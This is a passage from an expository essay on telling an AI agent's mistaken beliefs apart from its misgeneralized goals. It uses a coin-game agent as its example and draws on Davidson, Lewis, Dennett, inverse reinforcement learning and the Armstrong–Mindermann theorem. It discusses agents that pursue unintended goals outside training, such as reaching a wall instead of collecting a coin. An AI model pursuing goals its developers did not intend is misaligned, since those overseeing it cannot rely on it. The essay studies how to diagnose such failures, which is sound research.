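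Davidson assumes that an interpreter can tell when a speaker holds a sentence true, even before she knows what it means. Whether the speaker holds it true depends on what he means by it and what he believes. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson borrowed Ramsey's strategy of fixing one unknown to solve for the other. Ramsey fixed a credence at one half. Davidson fixes belief through his principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly agree with her own.

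So when the interpreter sees a rabbit, she assumes the speaker sees it too and tentatively translates "Gavagai" as "There is a rabbit". Suppose the speaker later says it when a cat moves in long grass. She could change her translation to "There is a small furry animal". But if he uses another word when he sees cats in good light, it makes better sense to say that he took this cat for a rabbit. Davidson thinks we need the concept of belief for cases like this, where what someone holds true differs from what is true. Each mistake she attributes may lead her to revise other translations, which may change the mistakes she attributes. She continues until the whole account fits what the speaker says and does.

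The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two parts of Davidson's principle of charity. Coherence is the assumption that a person's beliefs largely fit together rationally. Correspondence is the assumption that her most basic beliefs are about the things that cause them, so a belief normally caused by rabbits is about rabbits.

### Error against a background of truth

Davidson argues that interpreters have no alternative to charity. To say that Ada has a false belief about a rabbit, we need a reason to think that her belief is about a rabbit. That reason comes from what usually causes the belief and from her related beliefs. If Ada also thought that rabbits were made of brass, grew on trees and told the time, we would start to doubt that she was thinking about rabbits. Each further error makes it harder to say what the first one was about. We can therefore attribute a mistake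 only to someone whose related beliefs are mostly true.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if Davidson were right, the traditional sceptical worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world would not arise, which McGinn considers absurd. Davidson accepts the consequence and thinks such wholesale doubt makes no sense. Ellis objects that we can learn about the nature of belief from what an interpreter must assume only if minds are by nature open to interpretation, and finds little in Davidson's work to support that premise. Perhaps a mind could be so full of error that nobody could interpret it.

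Neither dispute has much bearing on the fork, because the argument limits only how much error we may attribute. The mistaken coin-seeker is well within that limit. Its true beliefs about the pits, the enemies, the effects of jumping and the direction of the wall give us a reasonable basis for saying that it is wrong about the coin.

However, Davidson often states charity as the stronger rule that we should interpret people as having true beliefs wherever that is plausible. This rule does count against the mistaken coin-seeker, because we can explain the right turn without any false belief by saying that the agent wants to reach the wall. It also gives us reason to prefer the choosy coin-seeker, whose belief about the coin is fairly accurate, to the mistaken one. That result is questionable, because it avoids attributing an ordinary mistake to the agent only by attributing a very strange desire.

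Davidson's later work makes the verdict less clear. In her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality*, Marcia Cavell explains that he extended charity to values, so that understanding someone also requires us to share many of their value judgments. Developers who want an agent to collect coins would then have some reason to attribute that desire to it. But they are trying to find out whether the agent shares their goals, so they can hardly assume that it does.

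### Choices between sentences

The method so far gives the interpreter beliefs and meanings. Davidson's "A New Basis for Decision Theory" (1985) adds desires by starting from preferences between sentences. The interpreter observes which of two sentences a person would rather have true, without knowing what either one means.

To then apply Jeffrey's theory, she must know how the objects of preference are logically related, for example which sentence is the negation of which. Davidson argues that choices can reveal one logical connective, the Sheffer stroke, from which we can build all the other truth-functional ones. *X* | *Y* means "not both *X* and *Y*", so *X* | *X* means "not *X*".

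We can see roughly how this might work from Jeffrey's averaging formula. "*X* or not *X*" is a tautology, with utility 0, so

P(*X*)·*u*(*X*) + P(not *X*)·*u*(not *X*) = 0.

Unless the person is certain about *X*, it follows that if *X* would be good news, "not *X*" would be bad news, and the other way round. Now suppose that an unknown connective ∘ shows two patterns in her choices:

- She is indifferent between all sentences of the form *X* ∘ (*X* ∘ *X*), whatever *X* is.
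- Whenever she ranks *X* above those sentences, she ranks *X* ∘ *X* below them.

The Sheffer stroke is the only truth-functional connective that fits both patterns. *X* | *X* means "not *X*", so *X* | (*X* | *X*) means "not both *X* and not *X*", which is a tautology. "Neither *X* nor *Y*" also turns *X* ∘ *X* into "not *X*", but it makes *X* ∘ (*X* ∘ *X*) a contradiction, and Jeffrey's theory gives contradictions no utility.

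Once the interpreter knows the connectives, she can use Bolker's theorem to assign credences and utilities to the sentences. She takes the person to hold true the sentences with a high enough credence, and uses charity to work out what they mean.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* asks how the interpreter could tell, at the first step, whether a person picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she believes it is. The method was meant to separate belief from desire, but this step seems to require that they already be separated.

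### What a reasonable agent would believe

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a different kind of charity. *Radical interpretation* (Lewis 1974) imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his history, and want to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. One of Lewis's principles, Rationalisation, requires that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Another, Charity, requires that he believe and desire what he ought to.

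What Karl ought to believe depends on his evidence. Lewis suggests that there should be a single inductive method, a way of learning from experience, that would lead us to roughly our beliefs given our evidence and Karl to roughly his beliefs given his evidence. Lewis's principle of charity therefore allows us to attribute a false belief to someone whose evidence supports it. For example, someone who has seen thousands of swans, all of them white, may believe that every swan is white. Similarly, Lewis looks for basic values that would produce our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with Karl's beliefs.

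At the fork, this version can allow a false belief that Davidson's stronger rule counts against. To see whether training made the coin-seeker's mistake reasonable, suppose it has played 998 levels. In all of them, the reward was at the wall and anything that looked like a coin brought a reward. At the fork, exactly one of these regularities must fail. Either the object on the left brings the reward, so the reward is no longer at the wall, or the object is a decoy, so something that looks like a coin no longer brings a reward.

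Laplace's rule of succession is a simple inductive method for such cases. If a regularity has held *n* times without exception, the rule gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of failing next time. Both regularities have the same record, so each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the agent treats them as independent, its credence that the rewarding coin is at the wall should be 1/2. For that credence to be 0.9, the agent must consider a misleading appearance about nine times as likely as a reward in a new place.

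We therefore can't tell from the training evidence whether the mistake was reasonable. That depends on whether a learner can reasonably trust locations so much more than appearances. A person probably wouldn't, because people know that moving a coin doesn't change what it is. But a network that has only seen coins at walls may not have learned this, and it isn't obvious that we should call it unreasonable for that.

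Lewis later added constraints, which *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) collects from his papers and letters. Some things are unintelligible as basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud. We should also avoid attributing desires with arbitrary conditions, such as a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. The choosy coin-seeker has a desire of this sort, because it wants the same coin 81 times as much at the wall as on the left. Lewis's constraints therefore favor the mistaken coin-seeker over the choosy one. They count much less against the wall-seeker, whose desire to reach the wall is quite simple.

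### Dennett's test of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also attributes the beliefs and desires that an agent ought to have in its situation, but he justifies this practice, which he calls taking the intentional stance, by how well it predicts behaviour. A chess player facing a computer can assume that it knows the rules and the position and wants to win, and so predict that it will make the best move available. If such predictions regularly succeed, the player is justified in attributing those beliefs and desires to the computer, and Dennett thinks this success is enough for the computer to have them.

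By this standard, the agent's turn to the right at the fork supports the wall-seeker and mistaken coin-seeker descriptions equally, because both predict it. To choose between them, we need situations where they predict different behaviour, such as after the agent has seen convincing evidence about the coin. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization is similar in that it also refers only to behaviour.

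The intentional stance is easy to apply to machines because it judges descriptions by how well they predict behavior, so we do not first have to settle whether a machine can really want anything. But when two descriptions predict equally well, this test gives no independent reason to prefer the one that attributes a true belief or an intelligible desire.

### Is there a fact of the matter?

Davidson accepts that several interpretations may fit everything a person says and does. He compares them to Celsius and Fahrenheit, and to grams and ounces, because two interpretations may assign different beliefs and meanings while capturing the same pattern in a person's behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* puts the idea strongly, saying that there can never be one unique, correct way of determining what people mean and believe.

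The comparison with temperature scales works well for a change in the unit of utility. But rescaling credences and utilities in Jeffrey's theory can change whether Ada thinks snow is more likely than her promotion, while switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two days was warmer. Davidson would have to say that there may be no fact about which she thinks more likely. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* reports that other critics have also doubted whether the indeterminacy is as harmless as he suggests.

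Lewis expected much less indeterminacy. He conjectured that at most one interpretation could satisfy all the principles perfectly. If several seriously different ones did, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints, though he offered no proof that further constraints exist. He allowed for some indeterminacy where a person's own attitudes are confused, as the desires of a compulsive thief might be.

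A realist about belief and desire thinks that one attribution can be correct even if no behaviour, actual or possible, would show it. On this view, if Ada thinks snow is more likely, an interpretation that reverses the order is wrong, however well it fits her choices. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* starts from realism and allows indeterminacy only where the person's attitudes are themselves indeterminate.

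These positions disagree about only some unresolved diagnoses. According to Ellis, Davidson thought that an interpreter who knew everything a speaker might do, and in what circumstances, could know everything the speaker believes. Davidson's claim that there is no fact of the matter applies to interpretations that would remain equally good even for that interpreter. A developer with a video of one right turn knows much less and may simply lack evidence. The wall-seeker and the mistaken coin-seeker would behave differently in other tests, so neither Davidson nor Dennett has reason to call the choice between them indeterminate.

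The dispute matters only for readings that agree about what the agent would do in every possible situation. A realist may still want to look inside the network to find out which reading is correct, while Davidson and Dennett would say there is nothing left to find. Developers could ignore the difference when predicting failures, since by assumption it would never affect what the agent does.

### The trilemma

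*Radical interpretation and decision theory* examines whether decision theory can support the claim behind radical interpretation, that someone who knew only the physical facts could use general principles to work out any agent's beliefs and desires. The theory would have to apply to ordinary people, who have beliefs and desires despite their inconsistencies. It would also have to start from purely physical information and arrive at a single correct interpretation. The paper argues that no existing theorem meets all three requirements.

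*It leaves beliefs underdetermined.* Jeffrey's conditions on preference allow several sets of credences, and for Davidson this leaves meaning underdetermined too. Suppose one set gives Karla, the paper's counterpart to Karl, a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, and an equally good set reverses the two figures. If she holds a sentence true when her credence is above 0.5, the interpreter doesn't know which of the two she holds true. Under the principle of charity, he should make the sentences she holds true come out true as far as possible, but he can't use the principle to find out which sentences those are. Jeffrey's rescaling can produce this case. If the utilities of the sentences are −1/3 and 1/2, setting *c* to 1 turns 0.6 into 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and 0.4 into 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.6.

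Deriving beliefs and desires from preferences demands too much of real agents. Savage's theorem requires preferences about impossible constant acts. Jeffrey's theory gives unique credences only if a person's utilities have no limits, but it would be odd if someone needed limitless desires to have beliefs at all. Davidson's version relies on Bolker's theorem, which needs more propositions than any language has sentences.

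*It needs information that the interpreter cannot have.* Choices don't reveal the comparisons of confidence that Joyce uses, or people's preferences about many of the conditionals that Bradley uses. Davidson might hope to observe choices between conditional sentences instead, which would require identifying the word for "if". His method for finding the Sheffer stroke would not identify it, because the conditionals Bradley needs are not truth-functional.

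The paper offers little hope of a theory weak enough to apply to everyone and strong enough to yield a single answer, though it does not claim to rule out every possible theory. That seems a fair assessment of the theorems it considers. But people who study a particular AI agent can manage with less than a radical interpreter needs, because they may only have to choose between a few readings. They also usually have information that he lacks, such as a complete record of the agent's training. They still face a version of the problem, though, because the record does not show how the agent interpreted what it saw.

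### A defence of Lewis

Elliott argues that the trilemma does not apply to Lewis, who never claimed that a person's preferences alone determine her beliefs and desires. To fit Jeffrey's theory, Karl's preferences need only match at least one set of credences and utilities. The further conditions in the theorem are there to make the proof work. Lewis also did not think that people fit the theory exactly, because according to everyday psychology, as he understood it, they are only approximately rational.

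Lewis's theory, as Elliott reconstructs it, relies on how Karl would act if he received different evidence. Karl may fear clowns even if he never meets one, because he would run away if he saw a red nose. Elliott contrasts this with the common idea that we can discover preferences by taking options away. Suppose Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. He would rather change lanes than continue, and rather continue than stop. If he finds that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and so decide to stop. Removing the option gave him new evidence, so his choice does not reveal what he preferred before.

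Elliott also stresses that Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admits that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way by considering Karl alone. A state of Karl's brain might count as a desire for fame because it normally makes people seek fame, even if it has some other effect in Karl. For a trained agent, this suggests looking at what an internal state usually does across similar agents, as well as what it did at the fork.

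Elliott's defence shows that Lewis's theory need not depend on a representation theorem, but it doesn't remove the underdetermination. We may know how an agent would act on different evidence and still be unable to tell the mistaken coin-seeker from the choosy one. Lewis expected this. Elliott quotes him as saying that the principles connecting mental states with their causes and effects would leave the content of those states badly underdetermined, which is why he needed the further constraints on which beliefs and desires are reasonable.

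We therefore have to rely heavily on those constraints, but Lewis only sketched them, with human beings in mind. We can be fairly confident that no human being has a basic craving for a saucer of mud. It is much less clear which desires would be unintelligible in a network trained only on this game, and a desire to reach the wall may be quite natural for it.

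## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and the no-free-lunch theorem

Computer scientists study a narrower version of the interpreter's problem that leaves out language. They ask what an agent is trying to achieve, given a description of its environment and a record of what it does there. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function behind a given policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that a large set of reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

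### Optimal and nearly optimal agents

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions and a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy.

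Ng and Russell assume that the agent's policy is optimal. This is true exactly when, in every state, the agent's own action leads to a next state that is at least as valuable, on average, as the one any other action would lead to. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a condition on the list of rewards *R*, which must hold for every action *a*:

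(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

P_π contains the transition probabilities under the policy, P_a contains those under action *a*, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹*R* is the value of each state.

Take a corridor of three squares (left, middle and wall) in which an agent always steps right and stays at the wall once it gets there. It could also step left, which does nothing at the left end. If γ is 0.9, the condition reduces to two inequalities:

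*r*(wall) ≥ *r*(middle)

0.9·*r*(wall) + 0.1·*r*(middle) ≥ *r*(left)

A reward of 1 at the wall and 0 elsewhere passes, and so does a reward of 1 at the wall and 0.8 on the left. A reward of 0 everywhere also passes, because every policy then earns the same. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggest a rule of thumb: pick the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

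Pieter Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used the idea to teach machines by example. They described each state by a list of features and assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of these features. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir inferred a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

People rarely behave optimally, and a method that expects them to may find no sensible reward that fits. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes. When actions have predictable results, their model gives each path through the environment the probability

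P(path) = e^reward(path) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and a path worth 3 more is about 20 times as likely. An occasional bad choice therefore counts as noise. The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means choosing the distribution over paths that matches the observed features and shows no further preference between paths.

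Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and learned how strongly each feature deterred the drivers. On held-back trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route on average, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

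### The assumption about belief

These methods assume that both the observer and the agent know how the environment works. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard definition gives the observer full knowledge of the transition function, which is often unrealistic. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) points out that most algorithms also assume the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, and that they learn the wrong reward function when those beliefs are false.

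Suppose a taxi driver avoids the motorway because he wrongly believes it is closed. A method that assumes his beliefs are true will tend to infer that he dislikes motorways. The same thing happens at the fork. If we count "has the rewarding coin" as a state, the mistaken coin-seeker is wrong about which moves lead to that state. A standard method assumes from the start that the agent makes no such mistake, so its inference that the agent values the wall more than the coin can't count as evidence for a wrong goal over a false belief.

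A small mistake about an agent's beliefs can cause a large mistake about its goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this for the three models of behaviour that most of the field relies on: optimal agents, agents that choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, and agents that trade some reward for randomness. For all three, assuming a slightly wrong transition function or discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

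### Harmless ambiguity, and ambiguity that experiments remove

Even if the agent is optimal and knows the dynamics, its reward function may remain open, for reasons that Amin and Singh separate.

*Representational* ambiguity is the harmless choice of zero and unit that Ramsey's scale also leaves open. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward under this heading, since no experiment can rule out that an agent is completely indifferent and acts as it does by chance.

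*Experimental* ambiguity comes from seeing too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, has a smaller reward, and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to *x*. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, then *y* must be rewarding too, and we can use the distances to learn something about the size of its reward.

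Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely set the transition probabilities can remove this ambiguity entirely. She first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent choices between pairs of states. For each remaining state *s*, she then lets the agent choose between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best state with probability 1 − α. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, the agent is indifferent when *R*(*s*) = 1 − α. She can test all the states at once and find each α by binary search, so the number of environments she needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the desired precision.

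These gambles resemble Ramsey's. Like the known chances considered earlier, they reveal the agent's reward only if the agent believes the probabilities that the experimenter has set.

For an agent that gives up some reward to act more randomly, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that much less variety is enough. The agent's behaviour under two discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, determines the reward up to a constant. Skalse and Abate find that when behaviour is observed in only one environment, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the inferred reward is used in that environment, but the reward may not transfer to a new one. This is a problem for studying off-distribution failures, which requires knowing what the agent will pursue in a new environment.

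### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a third source of ambiguity, which appears when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Their paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the theorem applies to any agent.

A planner *p* is a function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. It includes all of the agent's reasoning, good or bad, and its beliefs. The mistaken coin-seeker, for example, combines a reward for the coin with a planner that plans well but includes the false belief that the coin is at the wall. The wall-seeker combines a reward for the wall with a planner that plans well and includes true beliefs.

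Armstrong and Mindermann then give the observer all the behavioural evidence there could be. She knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with this evidence if *p*(*R*) = π. The theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.
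- For every planner *p* and every policy π that *p* can produce, there is a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

To prove the first part, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π for any *R*. The second part is true by definition, because a planner can produce a policy only if it maps some reward function to that policy.

The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. It works because a planner specifies what the agent would do with every possible goal, while the observer sees only what the agent does with the goal it has. The agent's behaviour fixes one value of the function *p*, at an unknown point, and does not constrain its other values.

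Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct from a policy. Let *R*_π be the reward function that gives 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other.

| Pair | Planner | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*_π, 0) | returns π whatever the reward | nothing |
| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | to make exactly the moves it makes |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | to avoid exactly the moves it makes |

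Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They tell us nothing about the agent beyond its policy.

A further pair is more disturbing because it can be as detailed as the true one. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Any evidence that fits an agent that wants to reach the wall and plans well also fits an agent that hates the wall and plans as badly as possible. Watching the agent in more environments wouldn't help tell them apart, because the two would behave alike in all of them.

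### What it costs to act on the wrong reward

Suppose a machine has to act for someone without knowing her reward function. Its regret is the value the best possible policy would achieve for her, minus the value its own policy achieves. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Tom Everitt and colleagues proved it for agents that see only a distorted version of their true reward.

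The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Let *R* be the reward function with the widest gap between the best achievable value *M* and the worst achievable value *m*. The greatest possible regret is then *M* − *m*. If the machine's policy has value *V* under *R*, it has value −*V* under −*R*, where the best achievable value is −*m*. Its two regrets are therefore

*M* − *V* under *R*, and *V* − *m* under −*R*.

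These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of *M* − *m* or more.

For example, suppose the machine must go left or right. Either going left gains her 1 and going right loses her 1, or the other way round. If the machine picks a side, its regret may be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for any sufficiently rich set of possible reward functions.

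The bound concerns the worst case and assumes there is no reason to favour a reward function over its opposite. Someone with good reason to think that people seldom want the opposite of what they seem to want can expect to do much better. Developers are also in a different position from the machine if they separate an agent's reward from its planner only to predict what the agent will do in situations where they haven't seen it act.

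### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't identify an agent's reward by choosing the simplest explanation that fits its behaviour. Scientists routinely choose between theories this way, and it might seem to work here too, because a planner that reverses every goal seems needlessly complicated.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Take the simplest compatible pair (*p*, *R*). We can turn it into a degenerate pair in a few steps. Apply *p* to *R*, which gives the policy π. Then write a planner that always returns π, and attach a reward of 0. Each step needs only a short piece of code, so if *K* is complexity and *c* is the length of the extra code,

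*K*(*p*_π, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*.

The degenerate pair is thus never much more complex than the simplest pair, and the same argument covers the other two degenerate pairs. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) takes only two minus signs, so those pairs also have similar complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of what a human being wants is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to contain information that the policy lacks. It must specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between cultures and within them,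 and sometimes change their minds. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs.

This part of the argument is only semi-formal. Complexity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true planner and reward are written as the single character "0" while all other pairs need enormous programs. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the steps above need at most *c* bits of code. This bound is plausible for any language that people use. But under this definition of "reasonable", the result about the degenerate pairs follows almost directly, and there is no agreed definition to use instead.

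The size of *c* also matters, because under a simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability. A pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely, so two pairs of "comparable complexity" may have very different probabilities. But the prior may not favour the sensible pair over its opposite, because the sensible pair isn't guaranteed to be the shorter of the two. Reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so if the reversal lengthens one pair, it shortens the other by the same amount.

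The conjecture is also harder to assess for an artificial agent than for a human. If an agent is highly competent, the shortest description of its policy may well be "plan well, with this goal". The sensible pair would then be about as simple as any other. The degenerate pair (*p*_π, 0) would contain the same program, relabelled as a planner that ignores its reward and does what an agent with this goal would do. Someone reading that program could still find the goal in it, but the simplicity prior wouldn't determine which part to call the goal.

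Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise (*p*_π, 0), which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has one part that is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But one can still divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each, which can split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

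### A fully rational agent with free beliefs

Many of these planners are very strange, but the problem remains without them. If we assume that the agent always plans perfectly given its beliefs, and leave open only its beliefs about the effects of its actions, any reward still fits any policy.

Let *R* be any non-constant reward function on a finite set of states, and suppose the agent receives *R*(*s*) on arriving in state *s*. Let *b* be a state with the highest reward and *w* a state with the lowest. Take any policy π, and suppose the agent believes that, in every state, the action given by π leads to *b* and every other action leads to *w*.

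By its own lights, the agent then earns *R*(*b*) at every step if it follows π, for a total of

*R*(*b*)/(1 − γ).

No policy could be worth more. If it departs from π once and then returns to it, it expects

*R*(*w*) + γ*R*(*b*)/(1 − γ),

which is lower by *R*(*b*) − *R*(*w*). Every further departure costs something too, so π is the only optimal policy given this belief. (If *R* is constant, every policy is optimal anyway.)

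For example, suppose the agent in the coin game wants only to be in a pit, which is worth 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. It jumps over every pit on the way to the wall because it believes that jumping will land it in one and that its later moves will keep it there. Following its policy is worth 10 to it, and any other move is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent is perfectly rational.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) treats an agent's reward function, its beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics as separate unknowns. The derivation shows that estimating them from behaviour requires some limit on the beliefs. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove this requirement, because in each new one we can again attribute beliefs to the agent that make its behaviour fit the reward we assumed.

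### Beliefs that have to follow the evidence

The obvious objection to the pit-lover example is that the agent should have noticed its belief was false. It expects each jump to land it in a pit, but it lands on the far side every time.

We can calculate how quickly the evidence should change the agent's mind. Suppose that the game has 101 states and that the agent starts with odds of a million to one in favour of its strange belief over the truth. Under the strange belief, a jump has a 1% chance of ending somewhere other than the pit, spread evenly over the other 100 states. Landing on the far side then has a probability of 0.0001 if the strange belief is right, and we assume a probability of 1 if the truth is. Each such landing divides the odds by 10,000, so after two they are 100 to 1 against the strange belief.

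A demand that beliefs follow evidence therefore excludes the belief in the derivation, which the world contradicts at nearly every step. How much it constrains the reward depends on what the agent has tried. Consider an agent that has always followed π and has learned exactly what π's actions do, but has never tried anything else. For an arbitrary reward function *R*, let *V*(*s*) be the true value of following π from state *s*. Arriving in *s* is then worth

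*W*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s*).

Let *d* be the state where *W* is lowest, and suppose the agent believes every untried action leads to *d*. The action it does take is worth the average of *W* over the states it might lead to, which can't be below the lowest value of *W*. So the agent expects no gain from any single departure from π, and by a standard result π is then optimal given its beliefs. The agent has no false belief about anything it has done, but we still can't infer anything about *R* from its behaviour.

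Exploration restores the constraint. Agents in reinforcement learning try many actions during training, and one that learned to play the coin game has presumably fallen into many pits. If an agent has tried every action in every state and learned the results, its beliefs are true and its reward must satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities. Real agents have tried only some actions in some states. Their evidence limits what they can reasonably believe about what they tried, and limits their other beliefs less.

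The mistaken coin-seeker is therefore a much more plausible explanation than the pit-lover. The coin-seeker never encountered a coin away from the wall in training, so nothing in its experience contradicts its belief about the object on the left.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Observation alone can't supply them, a limit they compare to David Hume's argument that we can't derive how things ought to be from any description of how they are. Davidson's and Lewis's principles of charity are normative assumptions in this sense.

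People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem. Since the theorem applies to people too, they say, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn by observation. That seems right for people, but the assumptions that work between them may not suit a trained network.

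A few assumptions exclude the odd readings of the fork. If we assume that the agent plans competently, we exclude the wall-hater with the reversed planner. Competence doesn't exclude an agent that wants nothing, or one that wants exactly the moves it makes, since that agent gets everything it wants. To exclude those two, we have to assume that the agent cares about some outcomes more than others and doesn't care about its own moves. If we also assume that its beliefs fit its training, we exclude the pit-lover. The wall-seeker and the mistaken coin-seeker satisfy all of these assumptions, so to choose between them we need a more specific assumption about how far the agent trusts a coin's location over its appearance.

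Another response is to look beyond behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. The cards alone make this unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice may call because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

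If Alice were a program, we could tell the two versions of her apart by reading the code, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. In a brain or a trained network, nobody has named the variables, so an observer must first work out what the internal states represent. Armstrong and Mindermann add that with a human Alice we would watch her on other occasions, for instance when she knew Bob's hand. But this also relies on assumptions about her, such as that she wants the same thing on both occasions.

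Despite the theorem, irrational agents can be easier to interpret than rational ones if the observer knows what is wrong with them, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality*. In one of their examples, a rational driver takes the same route whether or not she likes speed, because that route is best in either case. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes speed, so her driving reveals her preference.

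To test this more widely, Chan and colleagues simulated agents with various biases in small random environments and worked out what an ideal observer would learn about their rewards. They modelled two of the biases, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, as false beliefs about the transition function. Both could make an agent's reward easier to infer than if the agent were perfectly rational, and over-optimism of a certain strength helped more than any other bias they tried.

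These results don't contradict the theorem, because the observer in the simulations already knew the planner. When the observer instead treated a biased agent as merely noisy, her inferences could be worse than if she had ignored the behaviour and kept her initial guess. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noise. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's finding that a slight error about the dynamics can ruin the inference. The two findings are compatible, because Skalse and Abate ask how large the resulting error can get, while Chan and colleagues measured how large it was on average in their simulations.

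## Methods that infer goals and beliefs together

An observer who knows how an agent's beliefs go wrong can account for those errors when inferring its goal. Usually the observer doesn't know this, and has to infer both the beliefs and the goal from the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't be done without assumptions, so the methods differ mainly in which assumptions the observer has to supply.

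### Prior probabilities for beliefs and tastes

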